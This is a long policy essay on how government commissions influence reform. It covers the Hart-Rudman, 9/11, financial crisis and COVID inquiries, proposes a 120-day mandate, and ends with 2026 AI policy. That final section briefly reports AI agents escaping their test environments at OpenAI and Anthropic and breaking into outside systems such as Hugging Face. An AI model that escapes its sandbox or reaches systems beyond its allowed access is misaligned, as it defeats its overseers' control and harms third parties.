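Tama also tested whether commissions with more expertise have more influence, and concluded that political credibility usually matters more than specialized knowledge. A commission can borrow specialists from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which employ thousands of them. But if no agency understands a new technology, a commission of respected former politicians with no experts of its own could agree on the wrong answer and still be believed.

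### Reforms that might have come anyway

Some reforms that follow a disaster would have happened without a commission, as the early breakup of the offshore drilling regulator showed. Statistical controls can't fully isolate a commission's effect, because nobody can observe the same disaster both with and without one.

Officials also appoint commissions to support changes they already want. After a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger sponsored an investigation led by Robert Long, a retired admiral. Weinberger had opposed sending the troops to Lebanon. Tama credits Long's critical report with hastening President Reagan's decision to withdraw them, and former officials told him that it strengthened Weinberger's position. The report probably sped up the withdrawal, but Weinberger would have kept arguing for withdrawal without the report.

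The data also contain no commissions on civilian technology. The inquiries into Challenger and Deepwater Horizon are missing because they did not deal with national security. Quick internal reviews, like the one the nuclear regulator held after Fukushima, are missing because they had no outside members. Most national security commissions make recommendations for agencies that the president commands. A commission on a commercial technology usually needs a regulator or Congress to impose duties on companies, and the companies can lobby against those duties.

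Tama expects crises to help commissions on domestic subjects too, but he thinks those commissions have a harder job. His example in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011) is the federal debt commission that Obama appointed in 2010. Only 11 of its 18 members supported the final plan of tax increases and spending cuts, and the government did not adopt it. Tama gives three reasons: the members were divided, the public did not feel that the debt was a crisis, and the plan would have affected most people's standard of living. Twelve of the members were sitting legislators, who faced the same party pressures on the commission as in Congress. But the Solarium commission gained from including legislators because the parties had not yet taken sides on cybersecurity.

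Research outside national security is thinner but mildly encouraging. Thomas Wolanin (1975) studied 99 commissions and found that the president or Congress acted on an important recommendation from about half of them. *"Blue Ribbon" Commissions, Interest Groups, and the Formulation of Policy* (Ritchey and Nicholson-Crotty, 2014) examines state task forces that considered whether insurers should have to cover autism treatment. A task force's recommendation made a state much more likely to pass such a law, and neither the insurance industry nor autism groups had a direct influence on the result once the recommendation is accounted for. States that set up a task force may already have been leaning toward such a law. Still, no disaster prompted these task forces, and they considered a specific question that a legislature could answer with one law.

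### Two commissions on terrorism

The Hart-Rudman and 9/11 commissions offer a closer comparison because they worked on overlapping subjects within four years of each other. Each included prominent figures from both parties, and former congressman Lee Hamilton sat on both.

President Clinton and Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed in 1998 that the country needed a broad review of its security. The Defense Department chartered a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. It had 14 members and a $10 million budget, and it worked for two and a half years. In their final report, released on January 31, 2001, the members warned that a direct attack on American citizens on American soil was "likely over the next quarter century" and proposed a new agency for homeland security.

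The New York Times published no articles on the report, and President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined to be briefed on it (Tama 2011, *Reforming Homeland Security and Intelligence after 9/11*). According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, USA Today ran a short item under a headline about the nation's weak performance in math and science. Congress held about half a dozen brief hearings that touched on the report. Only two senators from the subcommittee, Jon Kyl and Dianne Feinstein, attended one in April. It was their third hearing in a year on the findings of a terrorism commission. They agreed with the report's warning but doubted that Congress would support a major reorganization.

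The commission was unlucky in its timing. Clinton and Gingrich had both left office, and the report came out 11 days after the inauguration of a president who had not asked for it. The members had also made the warning easy to miss. Only seven of their 50 recommendations dealt with terrorism, and officials had no obvious reason to act that spring on a threat that might arrive at any time in 25 years. A Los Angeles Times reporter said after the attacks that such vague warnings "don't really tell you a lot."

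After September 11, journalists rediscovered the report, and Senator Joseph Lieberman invited Hart and Rudman to testify before the committee he chaired. He then introduced a bill based on their main proposal. In November 2002 Bush signed a law creating the Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 organizations and about 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama that the department wouldn't exist without the commission. That may give the commission too much credit, since Congress would surely have reorganized something after the attacks. But Hart and Rudman had a worked-out plan ready when legislators wanted one, and Lieberman became keenly interested in it only after September 11.

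Congress created the 9/11 Commission in the same month, more than a year after the attacks. Victims' families had pressed for it despite Bush's initial resistance. The ten members, five from each party, published a unanimous report on July 22, 2004. More than six million people downloaded it and another 1.5 million bought the authorized edition, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *9/11 lessons not learned*. The members proposed a director of national intelligence to oversee all the spy agencies, and a center where those agencies would share what they knew about terrorists. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed the changes at first. Public support for the report overcame their opposition, and Bush signed the resulting law on December 17, less than five months after the report was published.

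The comparison supports Tama's finding about crises, but the two commissions differed in other ways. The 9/11 Commission had subpoena power, televised hearings and a public relations firm, and it published its report in the middle of a presidential campaign. The Hart-Rudman Commission would probably have done better with some of these advantages, even without an attack.

Both commissions also asked Congress to put homeland security under a single main committee in each house, and both largely failed. Each house named a committee, but many others kept authority over parts of the subject, and the overlap remained more than a decade later. The attack gave the 9/11 Commission enough support to overcome the president's objections, but not enough to make committee chairs give up power.

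### What a crisis does to the quality of advice

A government in a hurry to adopt reforms may not examine them. Paul Pillar, a retired CIA officer, made this criticism of the 9/11 Commission in *Unintelligent Design*, an article in The National Interest. He argued that Americans wanted reassurance after the attacks, not analysis, and that the commission took advantage of this. Its leaders timed their report for the election campaign, expecting the parties to compete to support it. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, endorsed all the recommendations almost immediately, and Bush had little choice but to follow.

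Pillar's strongest point is that the remedy did not follow from the findings. The idea of a director of national intelligence was decades older than the attacks, so the investigation cannot have produced it. By his account, the best-known failures before September 11, such as delays in putting suspects on watch lists, happened because officers did not use existing procedures carefully enough or had too much information to sort through. A new office above the agencies would not have helped with either problem. The post had three directors in its first five years. After a man with explosives in his underwear boarded a flight to Detroit in December 2009, critics accused the new offices of the same failure to share information that they were supposed to fix.

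Pillar had spent his career at the CIA, which lost standing in the reorganization. Congress is also partly to blame, because it gave the new director much less power over budgets and staff than the commission had wanted. Tama thinks the directors have still improved cooperation among the agencies. Even Pillar advised leaving the new office alone for the time being, since another reorganization would have its own drawbacks.

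Tama's argument survives these objections fairly well. He treats adoption as success, and by that measure the 9/11 Commission was the most successful commission. But public anger helps bad proposals as well as good ones, and legislators are likely to adopt whatever is available. As Tama says, most commission recommendations are old ideas that gain support once a bipartisan panel endorses them. That is a good reason to examine such ideas before a crisis, when people have time to object.

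### A report that came after the law

During the 2008 presidential campaign, John McCain proposed a commission on the financial crisis, and Barack Obama mocked the idea as "the oldest Washington stunt in the book." In May 2009 Obama signed a law that created one. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had ten members, six chosen by Democratic leaders in Congress and four by Republicans. Congress told them to establish the causes of the crisis by December 15, 2010, but didn't ask for recommendations.

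Neither the president nor Congress waited for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's findings. The Treasury published its plan for financial reform in June 2009, a month after Congress created the commission. The House passed its version of the bill that December. The commission held its first public hearing in January 2010, when the heads of four large banks testified. Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main reform law, on July 21, 2010, and the commission published its report six months later, on January 27, 2011.

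By then its members had split along party lines. The four Republicans had released their own short account of the crisis on the original deadline. A Hoover Institution commentary that month described the commission as "essentially disintegrating" and criticized the majority for refusing to meet the deadline. All six Democratic appointees signed the final report, in which they called the crisis avoidable and blamed weak regulation, reckless risk-taking and poor management at the banks. Three of the Republicans wrote a joint dissent, and the fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed federal housing policy in his own dissent.

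The commission's staff interviewed more than 700 people, and historians still use the documents they collected. The commission also referred possible crimes to the Justice Department. But its findings could not influence the law, and the members had disagreed so openly that each party could cite the version it preferred.

The 9/11 Commission took 20 months, about as long as the financial commission, and reported almost three years after the attacks. Its work still led to a law because the government had not yet decided how to reorganize the intelligence agencies, and because the victims' families and the election kept attention on the subject. Whether a commission is fast enough depends on when the government will make the decision it is meant to inform. The Treasury's 2009 plan already made it clear that the financial commission would be too late.

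### COVID-19 in Sweden and Britain

Sweden and Britain both investigated their handling of the pandemic, on very different timetables.

| | Sweden | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Formal start | June 30, 2020 | June 28, 2022 |
| First report | December 15, 2020, on the care of older people | July 18, 2024, on preparedness |
| Reports on the main decisions | October 29, 2021, and February 25, 2022 | November 20, 2025 |

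Sweden's government appointed its commission in the first summer of the pandemic, under pressure from opposition parties. Mats Melin, a former president of the country's highest administrative court, led it. The government asked for partial reports, starting with one on the spread of the virus in nursing homes, where many of the first victims had lived. The commission reported in December that the strategy of protecting older people had failed. Its members thought the main reason was the general spread of the virus, but they also blamed long-standing weaknesses in elderly care and held the government ultimately responsible.

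This report came out during the second wave, shortly before the first vaccinations, so ministers had to respond to it during the emergency. Few of its recommendations could help that winter, because hiring more nurses, improving medical care in nursing homes and reducing the number of staff on insecure hourly contracts would take years and a lot of money. In later reports, the commission called the government's early measures too few and too slow, but supported its decision not to order a general lockdown. Sweden had ended most of its restrictions about two weeks before the final report came out.

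Prime Minister Boris Johnson resisted calls for an early inquiry in Britain, arguing that it would distract officials who were still fighting the virus. He promised one in May 2021 and chose Heather Hallett, a retired judge, to chair it that December. Sweden's commission finished four months before Hallett received her formal terms of reference.

Unlike Melin, Hallett could compel people to testify under oath and hand over documents. The government went to court to avoid giving her Johnson's unedited messages and notebooks, and lost in July 2023. Members of the Swedish commission complained that government offices had been slow to give them papers. Hallett used her powers to build a far more detailed record, but her first report came out more than two years after England had lifted its last legal restrictions. In November 2025 she concluded that the government had done "too little, too late"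 in early 2020. She cited modeling that suggested a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave.

Johnson had some basis for arguing that an inquiry would be a distraction, but Sweden ran its inquiry during the pandemic without any obvious harm to its response. Britain also had a quicker investigation. In a joint report in October 2021, two House of Commons committees called the delayed lockdown one of the country's worst public health failures. They reached a central part of Hallett's conclusion four years before she did, with fewer powers and much less money. Hallett's advice is mostly about the next pandemic, so a slow report can still be useful. She had recommended a national exercise at least every three years, and the government held a large one in autumn 2025.

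### Who checks afterward

British governments usually accept most of what a public inquiry recommends, but few people check whether they carry it out. In 2017 the Institute for Government, a London research group, found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 public inquiries held since 1990. A House of Lords committee came to a similar view in 2024 and proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor inquiries' recommendations.

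People can die when a government neglects a recommendation. After a fire killed six people in a south London apartment block in 2009, a coroner advised the government to review its guidance on how fire spreads over the outside of buildings. Officials had still not finished the review in June 2017, when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people. In 2024, the judge who led the Grenfell inquiry recommended that the government keep a public record of all such recommendations and explain its reasons for rejecting any.

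In the United States, former commissioners have sometimes checked for themselves whether the government followed their advice. The 9/11 commissioners raised private money to keep working as the Public Discourse Project, and in December 2005 they gave the government more Fs than As. Congress passed a second law based on their recommendations in July 2007. Democrats had won control of Congress the previous November after promising to pass it, so the election may have mattered more than the grades. The former Deepwater Horizon commissioners gave similar grades, and Congress ignored them. Follow-up shows the public which advice officials have neglected, but it seems to lead to action mainly when somebody in power already wants to use it.

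### Commissions as damage control

Lloyd Cutler, a lawyer who advised Presidents Carter and Clinton, used to joke that a president in a crisis first blames his predecessor, then appoints a commission, then prepares to leave office. Some scholars are similarly skeptical of commissions. The law professor Mark Fenster put their influence between marginal and nil. *Presidential Commissions and National Security* (Kitts, 2005), a study of five commissions from Pearl Harbor to the September 11 attacks, argues that presidents use them to deflect criticism and keep control of policy. It also finds that some commissions published damning reports the president had not expected.

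Statistical research supports the cynical view of why governments appoint commissions. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, a study of British crises, concludes that politicians' decisions to appoint an inquiry depend heavily on short-term concerns about blame. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance* (2026) finds that Chilean governments from 1990 to 2022 appointed more expert commissions when the president was unpopular and when damaging events were frequent. They appointed fewer when events were severe or lasted a long time, apparently because handing the subject to experts had become too risky. If other governments do the same, some may avoid commissions in the emergencies where independent advice would be most valuable.

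A commission created for bad motives can still be useful, however. In January 2004 the chief American weapons inspector in Iraq told Congress that he had found no weapons of mass destruction, although Bush had cited them as a reason for the war. Within days Bush created a commission on the intelligence failure, led by Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge. It was an election year, and Bush mainly wanted to relieve the political pressure. Democrats complained that the mandate did not cover how the White House had used the intelligence.

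The commission's unanimous report in March 2005 made 74 proposals. Bush told agency heads to explain how they would carry out each one, and his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, met them frequently to press for action. The commission wanted to merge the FBI's intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism work into a single service under the new intelligence director's budget. It also wanted a national security division in the Justice Department. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, opposed the merger, and Justice Department officials disagreed among themselves about the new division, but both changes went ahead within about a year.

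Tama asked officials whether this would have happened anyway, and several said it would not, including a senior FBI official who acknowledged that the bureau had opposed the reorganization. That official's answer is better evidence than the ratings, because people who lost an argument have little reason to exaggerate the other side's influence. According to Tama's later article *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, commissions often propose centralizing policy, which makes them useful to presidents who want more control over their agencies. Bush therefore had his own reasons to welcome this advice.

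Presidents can usually ignore advice they don't welcome, even when the public reads it. In 1967, President Johnson appointed a commission on urban riots, and its members blamed white society for the conditions in Black neighborhoods. The report sold more than two million copies and embarrassed Johnson, but it led to no significant change in policy.

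## What should the mandate say if advice is needed within 120 days?

A president who wants quick advice has most control over a commission on the day he signs its mandate. Reagan gave the Rogers Commission 120 days to explain the Challenger accident, and it took 123. Few others have come close. The dates on the orders, statutes and reports of eight commissions give these intervals, in days:

| Commission | Event to creation | Creation to first advice | Creation to final report |
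|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2011 | 11 | 69 | 69 |
| Rogers (Challenger), 1986 | 6 | 123 | 123 |
| Kemeny (Three Mile Island), 1979 | 14 | 202 | 202 |
| Columbia board, 2003 | 0 | 75 | 206 |
| Opioid commission, 2017 | No single event | 124 | 217 |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 31 | 235 | 235 |
| 9/11 Commission, 2002 | 442 | 603 | 603 |
| Financial crisis, 2009 | 247, from the failure of Lehman Brothers | Findings only | 617 |

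Only the German commission and the Columbia board had given any advice by day 120, though the Rogers and opioid commissions were only three and four days late. Both commissions that Congress created took more than 600 days.

Much of the delay comes at the start. The 9/11 Commission's vice chairman, Lee Hamilton, said on day 71 that members were still arranging clearances, a budget and staff, according to OODA Loop (2003). They had not yet hired any investigators. Indiana University's *Lee H. Hamilton 9/11 Commission Papers* dates their first public hearing to March 31, 2003, which was day 124, when a commission with Reagan's deadline would already have had to report.

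### The question

Carter asked Kemeny's commission for six things, from "a technical assessment of the events and their causes" to a judgment on how well officials had kept the public informed. Reagan's order gave the Rogers Commission two tasks: to "establish the probable cause or causes of the accident" and to recommend corrective action (White House, 1986). In *Executive Order 13543*, Obama (2010) asked for the "root causes" of the Deepwater Horizon disaster and for "options" to prevent and limit future spills.

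The broadest recent mandate is in the U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced on March 11. The commission would propose laws to deal with "economic changes caused by the adoption of artificial intelligence". The bill lists 14 subjects, including schools, unemployment support, self-driving vehicles, robots in government and the electricity that data centers use. Thirteen months is a short time to cover them all, and 120 days would be far too short.

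A broad mandate helps a government find problems it would otherwise overlook. The Kemeny Commission examined the nuclear regulator because Carter had told it to. But a narrow mandate needn't limit an investigation much if it covers causes. The Rogers Commission could examine NASA's management because a bad launch decision was one of the causes of the accident.

If nothing has gone wrong yet, a commission has no cause to investigate, so the question in its mandate has to be about what to do. It might read: "Which steps should the officials named here take in the next six months, using powers they already have, and what evidence would justify reversing each step?" The government may pick the wrong question and get a precise answer to it. Adding a sentence that lets members report that something outside the question is more urgent would reduce that risk.

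A mandate can also require a commission to start from earlier work. The U.S. Congress's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* required the 9/11 Commission to review the findings of a congressional inquiry into the attacks before investigating the same subjects. But its members had trouble getting full access to that inquiry's files. Such a clause helps only if the mandate also requires whoever holds the files to hand them over in the first week.

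### Members, conflicts of interest and the chair

Congressional commissions have had between five and 33 members. Straus notes that large ones hear more points of view while small ones are easier to coordinate, and that giving more officials a say in appointments wins support but can slow the appointments down. Seven to nine members seems about right for a 120-day job, though Obama's order allowed at most seven.

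Presidents can fill a commission's seats immediately. Carter named 11 of the Kemeny Commission's 12 members on the day of his order, according to the White House's *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979). Reagan named 12 of 13 when he created the Rogers Commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe*. Warner and Rounds would instead give four congressional leaders 45 days to choose ten voting members, four of them sitting legislators. Four deputy cabinet secretaries would serve as nonvoting members.

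The harder choice is whether to admit people from the industry. Obama's order allowed members "representing" the oil and gas industry. Warner and Rounds would exclude anyone with a "personal or financial interest" in the commission's work. Read literally, that rules out an engineer who owns shares in an AI company, and perhaps a professor whose laboratory might receive funding the commission recommends. Yet their bill requires no financial disclosure, so the leaders would have to enforce the rule on the people they chose.

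The AI commission of 2018 had the opposite problem, since its members included four executives from companies that sold cloud computing. A workable middle course is to give votes only to people with no current stake, and to bring in company specialists as advisers who answer questions and leave before members deliberate. The drawback is that members would discuss an unreleased product without the people who know it best.

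Lawyers should check members' finances before the president announces any names. Henry Kissinger, the Bush administration's first choice to lead the 9/11 Commission, gave up the post rather than disclose some of his business records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Attack Investigators Complain About Hindrances*.

Carter and Reagan each appointed a single chairman, and Obama appointed two co-chairs. One chair can decide faster, but two from different parties make a report harder to dismiss as partisan. The U.S. Senate bill requires one Democratic and one Republican co-chair, one from each chamber. All four congressional leaders would have to agree on the pair, and both co-chairs would also have full-time jobs in Congress. A president in a hurry would do better to appoint one chair who can work on nothing else for four months, and a vice chair from the other party who must approve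 a few important decisions, such as subpoenas.

### Secrets and subpoenas

A president can order agencies to share what they know. Reagan told department heads that they "shall" provide the Rogers Commission with the information it required. Carter's commission could "request" information, and he directed agencies to supply it. Obama told agencies to cooperate only as far as was "consistent with their ongoing activities in response to the oil spill". That was reasonable while the well was leaking, but a reluctant official could use the same words as an excuse not to cooperate.

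Access to classified material takes longer. The law that created the 9/11 Commission told agencies to provide clearances "expeditiously" but only "to the extent possible pursuant to existing procedures", and it set no deadline. *First Interim Report* (Kean and Hamilton, 2003) reported on day 223 that the staff had the clearances they needed. By then the commission had sent 44 sets of document requests to 16 agencies, and most of the documents had not arrived.

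For a short inquiry, the president should choose several members who already hold clearances and let them read the secret files on behalf of the rest. The other members would have to trust them, which may be uncomfortable if the disputed evidence is secret. The mandate should also name one senior official to settle complaints about access, and give agencies a deadline of perhaps ten days. The FBI was slow to help the 9/11 Commission until the bureau's director heard about the problem and assigned more people.

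None of the three presidential orders has a rule on company secrets. Warner and Rounds would exempt their commission's records from the Freedom of Information Act. That would reassure companies, but journalists and researchers couldn't check afterward how the commission reached its conclusions. A narrower rule would protect specific trade secrets and test results for a fixed period and leave everything else open. It should also specify who makes the final decision when a company marks something embarrassing as secret. If the company does, the report may leave out the most important evidence.

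A president cannot grant subpoena power by executive order and must rely on Congress for it. Kemeny's commission got it on day 42, which would be more than a third of the way through a 120-day schedule. The President's Commission on Organized Crime, created in July 1983, waited 355 days until *Public Law 98-368* (U.S. Congress, 1984) granted it. Obama's commission never got it. Warner and Rounds avoid the wait by putting the power in the law that creates the commission.

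Subpoenas get evidence that nobody would volunteer, but they frighten companies and can disrupt prosecutions, so Congress has limited their use in several ways. To issue one, the 9/11 Commission needed the agreement of its chairman and vice chairman, or six votes out of ten. The Warner–Rounds commission would need both co-chairs to sign. According to the fact sheet *Subpoena Power and the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling Commission*, the House bill of June 2010 would have let the attorney general block a subpoena that was likely to interfere with a prosecution or government lawsuit. That is a sensible limit after an accident, though it lets a cabinet member block an independent inquiry's subpoenas.

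If someone refuses a subpoena, the commission may have to go to court, and the case could easily outlast a 120-day deadline. Subpoena power is therefore useful mainly as a threat. The U.S. Congress resolution of 1979 also let Kemeny's commission, with the attorney general's approval, order witnesses to answer even if their answers might incriminate them. Prosecutors could not then use those answers against them. This gets information quickly but makes some people harder to prosecute.

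Publicity is an easier way to put pressure on agencies. Congress told a commission on wartime contracting to notify the responsible committees whenever it couldn't get testimony or documents, and had a commission on veterans' care report every 30 days on how well the government was cooperating. Kean and Hamilton voluntarily published a similar assessment, agency by agency. They praised the State Department and called the delays at the Defense Department "particularly serious". Only a few days earlier, the department had promised to deal with them. A 120-day commission could publish such an assessment on day 20, when there would still be time to use the documents.

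### Staff and money

An agency that lends staff and money to a commission can get it started within days, but may also influence its findings. Reagan had NASA, the agency under investigation, provide the Rogers Commission with "funds, facilities, staff". Carter's commission relied on the energy and health departments and Obama's on the energy department, so neither depended on the regulator it was examining. It is better to use an agency that is not under investigation if one has suitable people.

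A commission that borrows staff can still have a rough start. Kemeny replaced his chief counsel on day 54 and his technical director in July, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. A six-month inquiry can recover from such changes, but a 120-day one probably couldn't, so the president should have a staff director ready before signing the order.

Congressional commissions have to worry more about funding delays. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding a Congressional Advisory Commission* (2026) reports that the Afghanistan War Commission needed more than a year to get access to money Congress had already approved, and put off its first official meeting so that the time allowed for its work wouldn't start running. Congress created a commission on the Olympics in October 2020 but didn't fund it until March 2022. The commission chose an executive director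 in January 2023 and began to collect data that March, 29 months after it was created.

Laws that create commissions usually only authorize funding, and Congress must then provide the money in a separate act. The Warner-Rounds bill would provide $5.25 million directly, so the commission could start spending as soon as the bill became law. It is less clear whether that is enough. Congress first made up to $3 million available to the 9/11 Commission, whose budget eventually reached $15 million and whose staff grew to nearly 80, according to ABC 17 News' *September 11 Commission Fast Facts*.

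The mandate should provide all of the commission's funding at the start, because a commission that must keep asking for money may avoid saying anything unpopular. Legislators sometimes prefer to pay in installments to keep some control over spending. An audit of a commission on the postal service, for example, found that most of its personnel had flown first class. But over four months, the sums are too small to justify the trouble of paying in installments.

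### Interim report, deadline and dissent

The 9/11 Commission was free to publish interim reports and used them to describe its progress. Warner and Rounds would require an interim report after seven months, but they ask for the wrong things. The report would have to estimate how AI will change employment over five and ten years in each of the government's six-digit industry codes, its most detailed classification, with about a thousand entries. It would also have to forecast federal revenue and list free resources for learning about AI. It would not have to recommend anything, so legislators might have to wait until month 13 for advice.

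An interim report takes time away from the investigation, and members may find it hard to retract what they have published. Both problems are smaller if the report is a list only a few pages long. Each item should name the action, the official who can take it, the law that allows it and the deadline. Members should include only steps that later findings are unlikely to overturn, the test the nuclear regulator's staff used in 1979.

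The mandate must also say when the deadline period starts. Reagan counted from the date of his order, while Carter and Obama counted six months from the first meeting. Obama's commission held its first hearings 52 days after he created it, so the six months became nearly eight. Counting from the first meeting gives members the full period for their work, but in an emergency it is better to count from the signature. Officials will make their decision on their own schedule, and a fixed date lets the government plan, although any delay in starting shortens the investigation. If members need more time, the mandate could allow a single 30-day extension for the final report but not for the interim list.

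A short deadline also leaves little time to bargain over wording. Most commission statutes don't say how many votes a recommendation needs, but a few require a large majority. A commission on Medicare in the 1990s needed 11 votes out of 17. A high threshold makes a recommendation more convincing, but it can also prevent the commission from making one. No version of the Kemeny Commission's proposed halt on reactor construction reached the seven votes it needed. Warner and Rounds ask for "consensus" recommendations, yet their rules let a majority of the members voting at a meeting adopt one, so with a quorum of seven, four votes could be enough.

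Deciding by simple majority, with a right to dissent, suits a 120-day commission best. Members who know they can publish their objections have less reason to delay the report, and officials who read the dissents learn which advice is shaky. Kemeny's report, for example, had about 20 pages of supplemental views.

### The reply, and what comes after

None of the three presidential orders required the government to respond. Carter took 38 days to respond to the Kemeny report. A week after receiving the Rogers report, Reagan gave NASA 30 days to explain how it would carry out the recommendations (*President Asks NASA Report in 30 Days*, Los Angeles Times). Both presidents chose to respond, but another might not.

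Under the Warner–Rounds bill, the secretaries of the treasury, commerce, labor and education would each have 60 days to send Congress an assessment of the final report. But the commission would be recommending laws, which only Congress can pass, and Congress would not have to respond.

For urgent advice, the mandate should give each official named in the interim list 14 days to accept, reject or amend each item and publish their reasons. Agencies will object that two weeks is too short for legal review, and some will reject an item because refusing is the safe choice. The mandate could also let officials defer a decision if they give reasons and set a date for making it.

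The Kemeny, Rogers, Deepwater Horizon and 9/11 commissions each had about 60 days to shut down after their final reports. Warner and Rounds allow 120. With the secretaries' assessments due by day 60, the members could spend the remaining 60 days responding to those assessments in public, which most commissions never get to do.

Someone also has to check later whether the government acted on the advice. About 11 weeks after the Kemeny commission was due to dissolve, Carter (1980) created a committee to track its recommendations in *Executive Order 12202*. A mandate could avoid such a gap by giving the job to an agency's inspector general from the start. For a technology that changes quickly, it could also let the chair recall the members once, six months later, for a week to identify which of their recommendations no longer make sense. The one-week limit should address the objection that commissions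 tend to outlive their usefulness.

### A calendar for 120 days

Suppose that three companies begin to sell a desktop machine that prints long strands of DNA, and that biologists warn it could help someone rebuild a dangerous virus. Nobody has been hurt. The president wants to know within 120 days whether to restrict sales, require safeguards or do nothing. With a start-up period of 30 days, the work might go like this:

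| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Lawyers check members' finances, and agencies choose staff to lend |
| 1 | The president signs the order and names the chair, members and staff director |
| 1–30 | Staff arrive and security officers process clearances. Evidence requests go out on day 3, with answers due by day 15 |
| 31–59 | Members question the companies and their critics, while government laboratories test the machines |
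| 60 | Members publish an interim list of up to ten actions |
| 61–85 | Staff investigate what the list left open. Officials reply to the list by day 74 |
| 86–105 | Members and staff draft the final report |
| 106–115 | Members vote and write dissents, while agencies and companies check the text for secrets |
| 116–120 | Staff print and deliver the report and brief the officials who will act on it |

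The last 35 days are hard to shorten, since the members have to agree on a text and others have to check it. Any delay at the start therefore comes out of the time for evidence:

| Start-up | Days left for evidence | Of these, weekdays | Interim list, 30 days after start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days, with a ready-made staff | 75 | About 54 | Day 40 |
| 30 days | 55 | About 39 | Day 60 |
| 60 days | 25 | About 18 | Day 90, after drafting has begun |

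It is reasonable to assume that the commission will need 60 days to start work. The Warner–Rounds bill allows that long before the first meeting, and Straus warns that a congressional commission may need six months. With 18 weekdays for evidence, members could hear from the three companies and a few critics, but would have to rely on the companies' own tests. If the president expects such a slow start, he should ask only for the list of actions and drop the long report.

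A ready-made staff would save 20 days compared with a 30-day start. Compared with a 60-day start, it would save 50 days and triple the time for evidence. The staff could be small, perhaps 15 people with clearances, an office and standing agreements with laboratories that can run tests. The nuclear regulator's task force on Fukushima, whose members already worked for the agency, took 104 days from charter to report. In quiet years, such a staff would still cost money, and good specialists may get bored and leave. They could spend those years running exercises and collecting data on the technologies most likely to cause trouble.

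Congress has already written part of a mandate in advance for one technology. After the Columbia accident, it passed a law that provides for an independent commission if another crewed spacecraft is lost. The law gives the commission subpoena power from the start, requires its final report to include minority views, and bars NASA from lending it staff. But the law creates no staff, and its clause on clearances, *Security clearances for Commission members and staff* in the U.S. Code, repeats the 9/11 law's phrase "to the extent possible" and, like that law, sets no deadline.

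## What is being tried and proposed for advanced AI in 2026?

The Trump administration has given a group of federal officials, the Super Intelligence Force, 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. The group adopted its charter on October 15, 2026 and should report by about February 12, 2027. Several critics want Congress to act as well, but they disagree about whether it should first appoint a commission, set up a committee of its own members or go straight to writing a law.

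### What prompted action

In July 2026, a team of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its agents had also left their test environments and reached other organizations' systems (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

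Existing law did little to make these incidents public. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, says the public heard about them from the companies, their victims, government testers and independent researchers. California had passed an AI law with a reporting duty only a year earlier, but state officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

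Leaders of the main AI developers were also calling for a slowdown and for government regulation. Zoë Baird, who advised the commerce secretary on technology under President Biden, wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) that industries don't normally warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe, and that when they do, "the debate about whether government needs to act should be over." That goes a little too far, since large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But the break-ins had happened regardless of the companies' motives.

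### The accord and the task force

At the end of September, Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and oversight by their boards of directors. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The accord had no penalties or timetable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its name can mislead because Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in federal documents the phrase now covers AI in general, including systems far from superhuman.

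Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, days after that meeting, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said it would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

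The members must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The White House wants them to identify new threats, especially from foreign adversaries. It also wants them to prevent overregulation (AFP, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). This assignment is far broader than the two tasks Reagan gave the Rogers Commission. The instruction about overregulation also decides part of the answer in advance, because officials who accept it will find it awkward to recommend strict rules even if the evidence supports them.

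The task force has no budget, and Congress gave it no legal authority. Its members keep the powers of their regular jobs, so this limits what they can require of companies more than what they can find out. Ferguson's agency can legally demand documents, and he had already opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments. Trump could also order companies to hand over test results under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did in 2023. But no member clearly has the legal power to keep a model off the market.

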